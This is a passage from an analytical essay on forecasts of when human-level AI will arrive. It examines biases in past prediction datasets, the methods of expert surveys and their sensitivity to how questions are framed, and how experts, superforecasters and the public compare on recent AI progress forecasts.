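The same reasoning applies to any set of distances. Let f(d) be the share of predictions that put AI d years ahead, and G(d) the share made at least d years before the analysis. If a prediction's distance does not depend on when it was made, the share of failures at distance d is proportional to f(d) × G(d). G(d) falls as d increases, so long-range predictions are under-represented among the failures. This bias is negligible only if most predictions are much older than the distances they give. AI Impacts estimated that the typical distance and the typical interval between predictions in the MIRI dataset were both around twenty years, so the bias cannot be ignored there.

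The bias may be milder in practice than in the example, because most of the 15 failures were old. A prediction made in 1965 had 47 years to fail before the 2012 analysis, so even fairly long-range predictions from that time had expired. But if the failures are nearly a complete record of early predictions, they add little to a direct comparison of early and late predictions. With only 15 failures, a share of 36% also has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye.

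Even a perfect match between older and newer predictions would not show that the newer ones are wrong, since a forecast of AI in twenty years could be right in 2012 even though it was wrong in 1965. Armstrong acknowledged in *AI timeline predictions* that AI might really be close this time, but he thought it extraordinarily unlikely that well-informed, unbiased experts would produce the same distribution of predictions as their mistaken predecessors. Whether he was right depends on why people predict AI as far ahead as they do.

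### Incentives and life expectancy

One explanation, as Armstrong and Sotala describe it, is that forecasters have an incentive to predict AI in 15 to 25 years, because they get credit for working on something relevant with no risk of being proved wrong during their current career. Bostrom adds that two decades is near enough to attract attention and far enough away to allow for a series of breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine. By contrast, a technology that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype.

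This explanation is hard to test because a similar one would fit predictions at other distances. One reader of Armstrong's first write-up had expected predictions less than 30 years ahead, reasoning that forecasters need only wait until people forget. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, another commenter pointed out that economists who forecast for banks also want to make an impact and avoid embarrassment. Yet their long-term forecasts cover about five years, and the commenter had never seen one beyond ten. Someone else there warned against choosing an incentive to fit whatever date people give, then using the date as proof of the incentive. AI Impacts considered the evidence for this explanation weak.

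The Maes-Garreau law is the more specific claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, formulated it in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 16% would fall that close if the differences between the predicted date of AI and the expected date of death formed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 25 years.

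In a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala also counted how many people expected to live to see AI, assuming a life expectancy of 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell before the predictor's expected death and 34 after it. This nearly even split shows no sign of a general preference for dates within the predictor's lifetime.

The predictors' ages provide another test. If the law held, a 30-year-old would expect AI in about fifty years and a 60-year-old in about twenty, so age and time to AI would be strongly negatively correlated. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 in the edited dataset, which is practically none. This is also mild evidence against the career version of the incentive story, in which people near retirement can safely give earlier dates than people who have just started work.

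### When a constant distance is reasonable

If forecasters always predict that AI is the same number of years away, they may be ignoring the world around them, including the passage of time. AI Impacts accepted this as some evidence against the predictions' accuracy, but noted that a reasonable forecaster can still expect AI to be just as far away after time has passed.

The simplest case is a constant yearly chance. Suppose that a forecaster thinks AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.965ⁿ, and the median wait is the n at which this falls to one half:

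n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.965 ≈ 19.5 years.

If ten years pass without AI, the chance of a further n years without it is again 0.965ⁿ, so the median wait is still about twenty years. The forecaster therefore keeps moving the predicted date later without making a mistake. Radioactive atoms behave the same way. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains that the median remaining lifespan can be the same from any starting time only if survival declines exponentially.

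A long run of failures would not greatly surprise such a forecaster. Someone who held this view in 1960 would have put the probability of no human-level AI by 2012 at 0.965⁵², or about 16%. In that case, every twenty-year prediction made before 1992 would have failed, even though the forecaster was right about the yearly chance.

The argument requires the forecaster to be confident of the yearly chance of AI. Someone who is unsure should lower it as years pass without AI. Open Philanthropy describes a family of rules that start from a chosen probability of success on the first trial and reduce it after each failure. Laplace's rule is the best known, but its 50% chance on the first trial is implausibly high for AI. If a rule of this type starts at 3.5% for the first year, the chance of AI in the next year is 1/(28.6 + n) after n years without it. The median wait then starts at about 28 years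 and grows by one year every year.

A forecaster who responds to evidence should place AI further and further ahead as years pass without it, unless something else happens, such as visible progress in AI. If that progress happens to offset this effect, the forecaster could keep predicting AI the same distance ahead. People who always say "twenty years" would produce the same pattern. The MIRI dataset cannot separate these explanations, because it records the dates people gave but rarely how they changed their minds.

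The expected wait for AI has shortened in later forecasts. In 2021, forecasts on the website Metaculus put the first "truly general AI" in 2049, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. The date moved to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 28 years to 15 and then to 10. A prediction that always stayed 20 years ahead would have moved two years later between 2021 and 2023, but the Metaculus date moved 16 years earlier. Survey medians among AI researchers have also moved closer since 2016.

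## What surveys of AI researchers add

The MIRI dataset mostly contains the views of people who chose to make them public. A survey can reach researchers who would never have written about human-level AI unprompted, and organisers can repeat the same questions to see whether the expected dates change. Some recent surveys also include short-range forecasts, which make it possible to compare experts with other people better than Armstrong and Sotala tried to.

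### Speaking up and entering the field

AI Impacts expected people with exciting things to say or strong agendas to make a disproportionate share of public statements. Someone who thinks AI is 80 years away has little reason to give a talk about it. Surveys, which people answer relatively anonymously, should give a more even sample of opinion.

To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared surveys with predictions by similar groups in the edited dataset, using the minimum probable year (minPY) for both. The six surveys gave seven comparisons because AI Impacts split Kruel's interviews into two groups.

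| Survey | Main participants | Median in similar public statements | Median in survey | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein | Others and futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
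| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that the surveys give dates roughly a decade later than similar public predictors do, and called this a ballpark estimate. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Using the midpoint of each range for the mixed groups, the survey dates are about six years later on average, and half of that difference comes from Bainbridge alone. This calculation also depends on which of AI Impacts' two medians for "others" is used. The six-year average uses 2062. With 2101, Bainbridge's participants gave a date 16 years earlier than similar public predictors, and the survey dates across the table become seven or eight years earlier on average. In the three comparisons without any "others", the survey dates are about five years later on average.

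Two other problems with the comparison probably make the difference look too small. Kruel's interviews are in both collections, so AI Impacts was partly comparing his interviewees with themselves. The minPY dates from public statements also tend to be late, whereas many surveys asked directly for a median. It is still plausible that people who volunteer predictions are more optimistic, but these data are too limited to show by how much.

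A survey of AI researchers cannot correct for optimists being more likely to enter the field. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limitations of expert surveys, citing AI Impacts. The bias could be large. If the dates expected by potential entrants form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 years, and only the more optimistic half enter, the average entrant expects AI about 0.8 × 25 = 20 years earlier than the average potential entrant. The medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by a similar amount, 18 years, although self-selection may explain only part of that gap. The bias should be weaker among researchers who publish at general AI conferences, because many of them work on narrow problems and did not need to believe that human-level AI was close to take up the subject.

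### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, in 2023 she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% took part. Earlier rounds had covered only two of these venues, the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The organisers offered payment, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to limit the bias from people with certain opinions responding more often than others.

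The survey team also looked up details of people who had not responded. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and those who did take part expected advanced AI earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. The MIRI dataset can't be checked this way, because there is no list of people who could have made a public prediction and didn't.

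ESPAI's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than the MIRI dataset's human-level AI, so HLMI dates should be somewhat later. Respondents assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Half estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half estimate the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The organisers fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the probabilities for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

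| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The first two dates are even closer together than first reported. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave the second date as 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, puts its own date, 2047, 13 years before the 2022 survey's, which implies that the second date is 2060.

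Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the distance researchers forecast to HLMI almost halved, from 45 years to 24. The 2023 figure falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years, so someone who saw only that round could take it as another example of AI being twenty years away. The forecast date moved from 2061 to 2047, whereas a constant distance of 45 years would have moved it to 2068. Most of the change came at the end of the period. The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the distance shrank by about as much as time had passed, and the distance then fell by 14 years in a single year.

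Part of that sudden fall may have come from inviting a wider group of researchers in 2023. AI Impacts found that this group gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, but its predicted dates could still have differed. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two rounds, which gave researchers an obvious reason to change their minds. AI Impacts titled its results from the 2024 round *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that expectations kept moving in the same direction.

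Before 2023, these surveys also fit the saying badly because researchers expected human-level AI to take about twice as long as it does in the saying. The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was 50 years, and the forecast from the first ESPAI, 44 years later, was 45 years. The similarity may be a coincidence rather than a sign that mainstream researchers kept human-level AI at a constant distance for those four decades, since Michie offered only a few possible answers and the two surveys used different definitions.

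### Why the survey dates are fragile

The 24-year figure in the 2023 result depends heavily on how the organisers asked the question and combined the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the unprocessed answers. When respondents were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, the median was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. Respondents received one of the two versions at random, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain the 20-year gap. Both supporters and opponents of the saying could therefore cite the survey, depending on which version they quoted.

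The gap is even larger when AI Impacts asks about occupations. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 round's forecast was a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and the FAOL date should be no later than the HLMI date.

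Sarma and colleagues cite this gap as an effect of framing, but they describe HLMI as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. Respondents could reasonably expect full automation much later than HLMI under that weaker definition, but the two dates are hard to reconcile under the definition ESPAI actually used. Perhaps respondents imagine a list of separate, well-defined tasks when they read the HLMI question, and whole jobs with all their complications when they read about occupations. In that case, neither date is clearly the one researchers believe.

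Adamczewski treated the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and pooled the answers. He also combined people's probabilities for each year using the median instead of the organisers' mean. The choice matters because opinion is so divided. If three people put the chance of HLMI by a certain year at 1%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. A minority who are confident that HLMI will come early can therefore bring forward the year in which the mean reaches 50%, while people who think it almost impossible can delay the year in which the mean reaches 80%.

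| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski's third change was to replace the original curves with flexible ones that match all three of a person's answers. The original type cannot always do this, and the fitted curve sometimes hardly reflects one of the answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of automation within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The new curves barely changed the combined dates, because such errors matter for individual respondents but mostly cancel out in the total.

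Adamczewski's date of 2073 is 50 years after the survey, far outside the range in the saying. He does not present it as the correct answer. He had only moderate confidence that pooling the questions was an improvement, and very low confidence in using the median. He preferred that people quote a range rather than a single year, and pointed to how widely the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

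The change between rounds is more reliable than any one date, because the organisers kept the questions almost identical and compared rounds using the same method. The date for full automation also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey (142 years ahead) to 2116 in the 2023 survey (93 years ahead). Researchers came to expect AI sooner on both questions, even though their answers to the two questions were far apart.

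### Experts, superforecasters and the public

ESPAI has no comparison group of non-experts, so it cannot repeat the comparison that the misread column spoiled. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, set up a panel that can make this comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the panel (LEAP), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting mostly political and economic events, and about 1,400 members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that the organisers chose especially engaged members of the public, who probably know more about AI than the average person. Because the institute recruits each group separately, analysts don't have to infer from a spreadsheet who was an expert.

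The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute asked the panel in April and May 2026, and defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the economically useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median dates are 24 and 21 years ahead, again within the range of 15 to 25 years.

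These dates are conditional, however. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and then the year they expected this if it happened. The median probability was 80% in both groups, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which makes their overall 50% date roughly 2057, or 31 years ahead.

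A three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the disagreement among the experts themselves. The groups differ more on other questions, including one about the time horizons of AI models, which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the models. The version used here is the time a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model completes with 80% success. Panelists rated impact on a scale where a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7 and a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8.

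| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040, forecast in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, forecast in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public's forecast date for the eight-hour horizon was seven years later than the experts'. Superforecasters' estimates of impact started well below the experts' and then rose to slightly above where the experts' had been nine months before. If new evidence caused the change, the experts' initial estimates were more accurate. But superforecasters then forecast the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did, so experts don't always expect the fastest progress.

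On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and close to the medians of the other two groups.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same kind of error in other forecasts. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the averages of all three groups, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with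 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

Todd concludes that experts underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public did. This is better evidence about expertise than anything in the 2012 comparison, because the groups are real and the forecasts can be checked against outcomes. However, it contains fewer separate tests than questions, because nearly all the misses came from AI models improving faster than the earlier trend implied. Any group that expected faster progress would have done better on most of the questions, whether it knew more or was just more optimistic. Optimists may be more likely to enter AI research, so either could explain the experts' better results. A period in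 which progress was slower than most forecasters expected would help to separate the two explanations, because knowledgeable experts should then lower their forecasts sooner than other people.

Todd notes, however, that most of the forecasters, like him, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. AI could therefore advance much faster than expected on tests while affecting the wider economy at the expected pace.

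### The mathematics forecast

The largest known miss comes from ESPAI itself. According to Todd, the median estimate in the December 2024 round was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, AI reached this milestone in less than two years instead of the expected thirty or so. He reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

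Their date for the mathematics milestone was already hard to reconcile with ESPAI's earlier results. A machine that does every task better than people must also be better at mathematics, so the mathematics milestone cannot come after HLMI. Yet the date for mathematics from the 2024 survey is seven years later than the date for HLMI from the 2023 survey. Different people answered each year, but this discrepancy suggests that many respondents do not work out how one milestone constrains another. Todd's own forecast was no better. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas.

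Shifting every survey date 28 years earlier would be too simple. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do all tasks, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest, and mathematics turned out not to be one of them. Researchers can predict dates for mathematics that are much too late and still be right, or even too optimistic, about physical work.

The same difficulty limits what LEAP's short-range results can show. Someone who forecasts a benchmark a year ahead can extend a recent trend and soon learns the outcome. The psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala cited suggests that skill develops under these conditions. Someone who forecasts human-level AI has neither advantage, so experts who are reliably better than the public over eighteen months may be no better than the public at judging how long the last and hardest tasks will take.
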